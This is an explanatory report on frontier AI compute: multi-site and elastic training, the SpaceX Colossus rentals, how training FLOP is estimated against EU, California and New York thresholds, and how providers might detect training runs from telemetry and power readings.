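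According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

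However, 12 billion parameters is small for 2026. In the paper's comparisons, the method does relatively better as models grow, but those comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model. Epoch AI's estimate of a one-third loss came from earlier versions of DiLoCo, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish this kind of "distributed" training, in which one company coordinates many sites, from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers pool machines with nobody in charge. Decentralised projects use many of the same methods, but Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. *Agora* (2026) lists three things that conventional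 training relies on and volunteers can't supply: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. A frontier developer that adds a rented site to its own may lose the first two.

### Chips, data and model weights

SpaceX had planned to train Grok on three connected campuses around Memphis, but ran into delays when it linked Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg also blamed ageing network equipment. Distance is very unlikely to have been the main problem, because light crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

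Colossus 1 also mixes Nvidia's older Hopper chips with newer Blackwell ones, while the other two campuses are mostly Blackwell, Asianet Newsable reports. In a training run that pools gradients at every step, the Blackwell chips would have to wait for the Hoppers. Inference avoids this problem because each copy of a finished model can run on matching chips at its own pace. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, in Tom's Hardware, suggests the chip mix may be a key reason Musk rented out the site.

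Looser coordination can make mixed chips usable for pretraining too. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes training a small model on two generations of TPU, where the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest even before more variation was added. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the slowest and 100% of the time when they didn't, with about the same model quality. Both generations were Google's, though, and moving a run from TPUs to Nvidia chips also means adapting the software and checking that the results still agree.

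Training data is a relatively minor obstacle. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model from 2025, trained on more than 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At 4 bytes each, 30 trillion tokens would fill 120 terabytes, which the 400-gigabit link could deliver in 40 minutes. Video takes up far more space, but a developer needs to copy it only once, whereas gradients cross the network throughout the run.

Protecting the weights is harder. A developer can encrypt them in storage and in transit, but the chips ordinarily need them unencrypted to run the model, so whoever operates the machines may be able to copy them. Some newer chips can shield their memory from the operator, which reduces the risk but adds work. Inference, rollouts and multi-site pretraining all put at least one complete copy of the model at each site. A developer that rents from a rival must therefore either trust its own safeguards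 and the rival's security, or send only jobs that use less valuable models.

### Checkpoints and elastic training

Large runs constantly lose machines, even when nobody withdraws them. Developers protect their work with checkpoints, saved copies of a model in training from which the run can restart. A checkpoint holds the weights, the training software's running records and the run's place in the data.

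Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 has an often-cited example. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 3.1 hours. A developer in that position has to decide how often to save. If a checkpoint takes *C* minutes and the developer saves every *T* minutes, saving uses up *C*/*T* of the time. If failures come every *M* minutes on average, each one destroys about *T*/2 minutes of work, which comes to *T*/(2*M*) of the time. The sum of these two losses is smallest when

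*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and a failure occurs every 186 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work would then each take about 5% of the run, not counting restart time.

A run with ten times as many chips has breakdowns about ten times as often. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. At three interruptions an hour, the same formula gives a checkpoint every six minutes, and the two losses together would take up nearly a third of the run.

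Google instead used elastic training, which continues while machines join or leave. When a group of chips failed, the system dropped it, reorganised the rest within tens of seconds and carried on at about 97% of full speed. Previously the whole run would have waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on reorganising, and the other half on rare failures of the elastic system itself.

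Decoupled DiLoCo goes further, since the failure of one learner doesn't interrupt the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, eight learners did useful work 88% of the time. The paper reports 58% for ordinary elastic training. This is a fairer comparison than the 27% in Douillard's summary, which is for conventional training without elasticity.

The same technique lets a pretraining run use extra chips when they are temporarily available. The Google team started with four learners and added more for part of the run, to simulate using chips that become free at night. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38%, with no loss of quality. Doubling did not speed up ordinary training, which spent too much time copying the model to new machines and pooling gradients over slow links. The model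 had only 2 billion parameters, so the result shows that the method works in principle, but not yet that a frontier run could grow and shrink in the same way.

Trying to stop a run by removing machines usually delays it but doesn't destroy the model. An elastic run that loses a quarter of its chips can continue at roughly three quarters of its speed. If it loses all of them, the developer still has the last checkpoint and, on the Llama 3 figures, would lose at most about 19 minutes of training.

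To resume training elsewhere, the developer needs a copy of the checkpoint outside the lost site and enough suitable chips. A full checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model might take up 20 terabytes, which the 400-gigabit link could move in under seven minutes, but finding tens of thousands of free chips could take months. If a developer kept all its checkpoints at the rented site, the provider could cut it off from the model as well as the machines.

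### The SpaceX rentals

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1. SpaceXAI said the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and expected Anthropic to use them to expand capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. Upstox reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, wrote that the company would start ramping up inference there "in the next few days". Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

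The rental soon extended beyond one site. The agreement covers capacity at both Colossus and Colossus 2, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for its share sale, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May. SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time. By July the total was about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Early descriptions of the deal as inference capacity reflect Anthropic's initial plans. Nvidia's chips can handle both training and inference, so Anthropic may since have put some of them to other uses.

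Google's agreement with SpaceX covers about 110,000 GPUs and runs from October 2026 to June 2029. Mathur, in *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord*, interprets it as bridge capacity until Google's own data centres catch up with demand. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, so it couldn't easily extend a similar training run onto these Nvidia machines. It could more easily use them for inference, smaller research jobs and work for its cloud customers.

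SpaceX also has to divide its chips between tenants and its own projects. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, by late November the two rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, while Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

Renting chips for inference can speed up training even if no training takes place on them. Suppose a developer uses 600,000 chips to serve customers and 400,000 for training. It rents another 200,000 and moves a third of its customers' requests there. It can now train on 600,000 of its original chips, 50% more than before. An outsider who looked only at the rented site would see only inference.

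Anthropic is well placed to do this. TechInformed reports that Amazon remains its primary training partner. In 2025, Anthropic was pausing training on Amazon's chips during the day, and enough inference capacity in Memphis could let it avoid those pauses. How much it has gained is unclear, because it used at least part of the new capacity to raise customers' usage limits, and serving extra demand doesn't free other chips for training.

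## How the compute used in training is measured

Some legal obligations apply once the total FLOP used to make a model exceeds a training threshold. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in California and New York. Developers estimate the total either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its training data, because no meter in a data centre displays it.

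### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, and the job achieves 40% of that. The total is

100,000 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

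The cluster passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> after about 29.

The developer has records of the number of chips and the running time, and the chip maker publishes the peak speed. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the job achieves, is harder to determine because it depends on the model, the software and the network. At 30% utilisation the same run uses 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and at 50% it uses 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Both figures are far above every threshold, so the uncertainty matters mainly for runs close to a threshold.

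A chip also has several peak speeds, because it can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer had used 8-bit ones could underestimate the compute used by half. Some advertised speeds are double again, because they apply only when the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, however long the numbers are. The US export-control measure of chip speed, total processing performance, instead gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

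For a cluster with several types of chip, the guidelines recommend averaging the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is slightly wrong if the types differ in utilisation. For example, a cluster might have 60,000 H100s at 40% and 40,000 newer chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, at 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 5.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second for the whole cluster, but calculating each group separately and adding the results gives 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results. An elastic run may gain and lose machines several times an hour, so it is easier to total the hours that each chip ran.

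### Estimating from the model

The alternative is to count the operations that the training itself requires. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from two stages of work. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. A dense model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters would therefore need to train on about 51 trillion tokens to use as much compute as the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s.

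A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can make this estimate in advance without guessing utilisation. The developer has to count every pass over the data. One model in the Commission's guidelines was trained on 61 billion different tokens but went through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula can be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them on each token, using the full number overstates its training compute twentyfold. The correct number to use is the 50 billion "active" parameters. Many companies keep their models' active parameter counts secret, so outsiders often can't make the correction.

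Long documents cause a smaller error in the other direction, because the formula omits the work a language model does to compare each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the guidelines cite, implies that this work, as a fraction of the formula's result, is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). For a model 16,384 values wide, it adds about 4% with 8,192-token texts and about 67% with 131,072-token texts. The guidelines treat the extra work as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the text length, but every large language model meets that condition, even when the extra work is substantial.

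Comparing the two methods can expose a bad assumption. The guidelines estimate that an unnamed language model with a billion parameters used 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the formula, a model of that size would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. No other language model in the guidelines processed more than 36 trillion. If this model also processed 36 trillion, its utilisation was only about 16%, and the Commission's figure is three times too high. Alternatively, some of the chip time may have been used for other work.

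The methods also treat repeated work differently. A hardware estimate includes any steps the chips repeat after a restart, unless the developer subtracts them, whereas the model formula leaves them out. The same is true of recomputation, where the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Recomputing everything raises the work from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter and token, so a count of all the chips' operations could be a third higher than the formula's result.

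### Records and audits

Four kinds of record can support an estimate.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which job ran on which chips, and when | How hard the chips worked | Developer |
| Chip counters | How busy each chip was | Which model the work was for | Whoever administers the machines |
| Invoices | Chip-hours the customer paid for | Whether the chips were busy or idle | Developer and compute provider |
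| Power readings | Electricity used by a rack or building | Which job used it | Site operator |

Invoices are the easiest records for a second party to check, because the buyer and the seller both have a copy. The 90-day run would appear as 216 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip for one hour). At full speed, the chips could do 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, which is the most the run could have used. If the developer reported only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an auditor could calculate an implied utilisation of 6.5% and ask what else the chips had been used for.

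If a developer rented more compute than it reports using for training, there may be an innocent explanation. A developer with a take-or-pay contract may have left some chips idle, or used them to serve customers for part of each day. A developer that owns its chips receives no rental invoice, so an auditor would have to start from purchase records.

Power readings are harder to fake than a spreadsheet because the site operator and the electricity company can both measure supply, but converting them into FLOP requires knowing which chips the site uses. Epoch AI's figures imply that a megawatt-hour could power about 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP at Colossus 2 and about 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> at New Carlisle if the chips ran at full speed. Readings are therefore most useful as a check on other records, since a full load on the meter while the logs show an idle cluster means that one of the two is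 wrong.

Only the scheduler logs connect chip time to a particular model, and the developer writes the labels in them. An auditor could compare the logs with invoices and power readings to find missing chip-hours. It would be much harder to catch a developer that recorded all its chip-hours but labeled some of its training as research or inference. The auditor would then need the training program's own records, such as the number of tokens processed and the dates of checkpoints, which also belong to the developer.

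European regulators can demand some of this material. Developers must keep technical documents that cover computing resources and energy use, and must give them to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has also been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. These include requests for information, access to models for testing, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The same document describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's first choice, so a full audit of a developer's logs is likely to be rare.

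### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", including safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. The European Commission's guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough test of whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose".

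Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or of learning that they will. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins, because they have to reserve the chips by then. In the 90-day example, the developer would know from its plan that it would pass the threshold, so the two weeks would start before the third day of training. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute through later training.

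The developer must describe its method and give its estimate to two significant figures in the notification, but the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> and passed the threshold without knowing it.

The guidelines' general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and other later training by the same developer. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

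In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation uses 20 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, so counting only updates to the weights would miss about 77% of the compute. The guidelines don't mention discarded attempts by name, but they are very similar to discarded synthetic data and contribute to the model's abilities.

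Several other kinds of compute need not be counted:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that do not improve the model
- research that only taught the staff something, and failed experiments in generating data
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output
- training auxiliary models, such as the graders used in reinforcement learning
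- recomputation to save memory

The Commission doesn't say how to treat the compute from a large pretraining run that the developer abandons. If the developer starts again from scratch, that compute is probably excluded as research that only informed the staff. If the developer continues from an old checkpoint, the compute used to produce the checkpoint counts, because the guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that go into the new model.

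The exclusion for public data can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters on 10 trillion tokens generated by a dense model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the text is private, both count towards the smaller model's total, which is then 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above the threshold. If the text is public, only the 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> used for training counts, and the same model falls below the threshold. The Commission excludes public data because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other text on the internet.

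A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model from the 90-day run, that limit is about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit under the guidelines is a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Knowing the original figure could therefore let a company use about 30 times as much compute on this model before becoming responsible for it.

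The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, and its argument can't rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the leading models or has a comparable impact.

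The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The 10<sup>25</sup> figure also stayed the same. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

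California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition almost word for word. In both states, the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

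| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Effect | Presumption the developer can contest | Fixed definition | Fixed definition |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, under the guidelines | Not specified | Not specified |
| Margin of error | 30%, under the guidelines | Not specified | Not specified |
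| Way to cover a model below the threshold | Designation by the Commission | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The state definitions leave more to interpretation than the European guidelines do. Neither specifies whether compute for generating training data counts, which could determine whether the law applies to a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. If the developer used 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, its model would pass 10<sup>26</sup> only if more than three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute counted. A developer that left out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning could easily conclude that the law did not apply.

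Both laws can apply before training ends, since a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started a run and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. If a company fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, the compute for the original run counts towards the model's total, but the company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

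California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify which models the law covers. At present, they would have to rely largely on the developer's disclosures or on outside estimates.

New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought it close to California's law. The state thresholds may not last, because a bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure but would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's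 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that, according to a sponsor's summary dated 19 November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. Congress had not passed it by late November.

### Training compute as a sign of risk

Lawmakers care about training compute because they expect it to indicate which models could do serious harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes the fullest case for using it as a first filter. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage. Developers can also estimate compute before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Because large runs cost so much, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

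The claim about verification is the weakest of these. Another party can use invoices to estimate the maximum compute a run could have used, but it needs the developer's logs to find the actual total. Compute is much easier to estimate before training, because the developer's plan already contains the number of chips and the length of the run. A regulator can't test the model's abilities at that stage because the model doesn't exist yet.

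Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge the same limits as Sastry and colleagues, including the effect of better algorithms. They therefore recommend that a threshold only trigger closer scrutiny and that lawmakers have a way to update it.

Critics think that training compute is now too loosely linked to capability. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that a developer can add ability after training by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, connecting it to tools and memory, or compressing it so that it runs on ordinary computers. Ansari also cites Sara Hooker's earlier argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not always rise with compute.

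Extra compute at inference challenges the EU and state thresholds most directly, because neither counts it. Ansari suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures are illustrative, not experimental. If the smaller model had a tenth as many parameters and needed 1,000 attempts to match one answer from the larger model, each problem would take 100 times as much compute to solve.

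Making 1,000 attempts with the smaller model for every answer would be very expensive for a company with millions of customers, which might do better to train the larger model, but not for someone with a single dangerous task. If the larger model has 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and its answer is 10,000 tokens long, it uses about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The smaller model's 1,000 attempts would use 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could do in about an hour and a half. The person would still need a way to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy for some tasks, such as breaking into a test computer, and hard for others.

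Distillation creates a similar gap. A small model can acquire abilities from a large one, but the compute that trained the large one doesn't count towards the small one's total. The EU does count the compute used to generate private training text, although a developer that buys the text from a rival may not know how large the rival's model is. If the same developer made both models, regulators would at least have been monitoring the large one, but that helps less when another company makes the small one.

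Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. All three laws cover it to some extent, but equal amounts of compute may not add equal amounts of risk. If a developer used a tenth of its total compute to train a model to find security flaws, the result could be far more dangerous than if it had used that tenth on general text. The two models would have the same compute total, so distinguishing them would require testing what each can do.

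Ansari concludes from these developments that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier. But the case for using a threshold as a first filter requires only that most of the models worth examining lie above it and that few harmless ones do. Ansari also accepts thresholds as a useful preliminary screen. The disagreement is about what the law should do with the models that the screen misses. The EU can designate them individually, but California and New York would have to change their definitions to cover them.

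A compute threshold that stays fixed while developers use more compute covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Raising it would ease the burden on their developers, but would also exempt models that better algorithms had made dangerous with less compute.

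Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year, but in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

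Developers already use measures other than training compute to decide which models need the strongest safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU rules, applies to the models that those laws cover. FLOP mainly determines which models are covered, and OpenAI then assigns them to risk tiers by capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks, does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

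## What providers and outside observers can see of a training run

A training threshold works only if someone knows how much compute a developer has used, and most of that information comes from the developer. Compute providers, electricity companies and analysts with satellite images can see parts of a training run, but they usually can't tell which model the chips are training or on what data.

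### From the customer's account to the satellite image

The signals below run from the closest to the job to the furthest away.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it reveals | What it can't show | What it exposes about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | Compute provider | Who pays, and for which machines | What the machines did | Spending and growth |
| Chip count and job length | Whoever schedules the jobs | Whether a large training run was possible | Whether one took place | Size and timing of projects |
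| Network traffic | Whoever runs the switches | Whether many chips are working in step | The content, if encrypted | How the developer divides a model among chips |
| Chip telemetry | Whoever runs the machines' software | How hard each chip is working, and often whether it is training | Which model it is training | Hints about the model's size |
| Site power | Site operator and electricity company | The total load and how it varies | Which customer or job caused it | When large jobs start and stop |
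| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | A site's size and rough capacity | Who uses it, and for what | Construction plans |

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers can fake many of the personal details in an account but can hardly alter the record of which machines they booked and for how long. That record is the simplest sign of a large training run. In 2024, a customer who booked tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning one.

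Billing data is less informative about how chips are used when the rental is long. A company that books 50,000 chips for two months probably has a particular job in mind, but one that rents them for five years under a take-or-pay contract gets much the same bill whether it trains a model, serves customers or leaves the chips idle.

Network traffic can help distinguish pretraining from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern and send little to the internet, while chips that serve customers work in small groups and handle a constant flow of outside requests. The pattern also depends on how the developer has split the model across chips, and the developer may want to keep that secret. Traffic between sites is a weaker clue, because a developer using a method such as DiLoCo may synchronise its sites only once every few hundred steps.

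Telemetry is the set of readings a chip produces about its own operation, such as its temperature, power draw and memory use. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that six commercial providers said in 2023 and 2024 that companies often collect such data to improve their services.

The site's total power draw is a much cruder measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, an older language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That averages 150 kilowatts, about the draw of one or two modern Nvidia racks, which nobody would notice in the total for a gigawatt campus. A frontier training run draws far more power, but so does inference for a popular chatbot.

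Satellites work best for finding sites and estimating how much compute they could hold. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

### Managed services and dedicated clusters

On a managed service, the provider runs the operating system and the scheduler, and the customer submits jobs. The provider can therefore record when each job started, how many chips it used and how busy they were. It generally can't inspect the customer's code or training data, because providers design their services to prevent that.

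A large developer that rents a dedicated cluster often wants to run this software itself. The provider then supplies working machines, electricity and cooling, and the developer decides what the machines run. The developer keeps the job records, and also the telemetry readings unless the contract gives the provider access. The provider still has its invoices and power meters, and may have data from the network switches.

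Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish a tenant who controls only its own programs from an operator who controls all the software on the machines. Unless the hardware has special protection, the operator could switch off the telemetry or replace it with false readings. A developer with a dedicated cluster has much of the operator's control over software but doesn't control the building, so its provider could still put a meter on the power cable.

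If a developer leases the chips and the building separately, as Anthropic does at some sites, there may be no cloud company to keep records. The chips' owner needs to know that the rent is paid and the racks are still in place, and the landlord knows roughly how much power the racks use.

### The proposal to make providers intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, proposed that governments use compute providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would secure models and data, keep records, and verify customers' identities and declared activity. They could also enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access.

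Providers already routinely guarded their buildings and networks, kept billing records and closed the accounts of customers who broke their terms. Heim and colleagues thought the usual security would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They also found that a provider couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

A US executive order of October 2023 called for providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026, overseas data centre operators have in some cases needed a US licence to supply significant computing power to companies based in China. To comply, an operator has to know who its customers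 are, but it doesn't have to know what they are computing.

Verification of the work itself has progressed least. When Ansari reviewed the rules in April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

### How workload classification would work

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals whether a job is training, inference or something else. *Governing Through the Cloud* sets out a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It then runs or simulates known jobs on that hardware, records the signals they produce, and uses them to set simple thresholds or train a classifier. In operation, the provider asks each large customer to declare what it will run, compares the declaration with the classification, and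 investigates if the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

In a promising early result, classifiers trained on readings from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warned against relying on this figure because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. They also said that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

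Rahman and Tajdari have since done a larger test. They recorded nine telemetry readings a second from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and trained a classifier to detect training. It was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs.

That false-positive rate matters more when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would probably find all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A provider could use the warnings to decide which customers to question, but would need more evidence before cutting any of them off.

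Disguised jobs are harder to identify. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, including mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others, to simulate a new disguise. It detected at least 90% of the runs in 15 families, but its accuracy on the most difficult jobs was 43–87%. None of the tests used more than eight GPUs at once. A frontier run is thousands of times larger, so it is easier to notice, but its signals may differ from those in the tests.

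Even when a workload is correctly labelled as training or inference, the label can mislead a provider about whether the compute counts towards a threshold. A provider that hosted only the rollouts for a reinforcement-learning run would correctly classify the work as inference, but under the EU's guidelines the compute would probably count towards the model's training total. A job correctly labelled as training may be a small fine-tuning run that no threshold covers.

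### Detecting training from its power draw

The operator's software can't change the readings of a power meter outside the chips, as it could with telemetry. But power-based detection could misclassify other work as training, because climate simulations and financial models, for example, can also keep a large computer busy for weeks. Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had quantified these false positives, and concluded that regulators should not base decisions on the method until one had.

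Two later studies have started to fill this gap. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, an Nvidia GPU newer than the H100, and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the weights.

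Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to hide the training. The most effective method updated only a small set of added weights and ran inference between updates. A classifier trained on other disguises caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. All four disguises they tested slowed training, by 28% to 69%. But fitting probes to every GPU in a frontier cluster would take a huge amount of work, and the auditor would probably need staff on site constantly.

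One meter for the whole site would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In each pretraining step, the chips use a lot of power while they calculate and less while they pool their corrections. Thousands of chips do this together, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

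The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Using five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% once the rhythm drifted substantially. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because at one a second the sonar method detected only a third of the runs.

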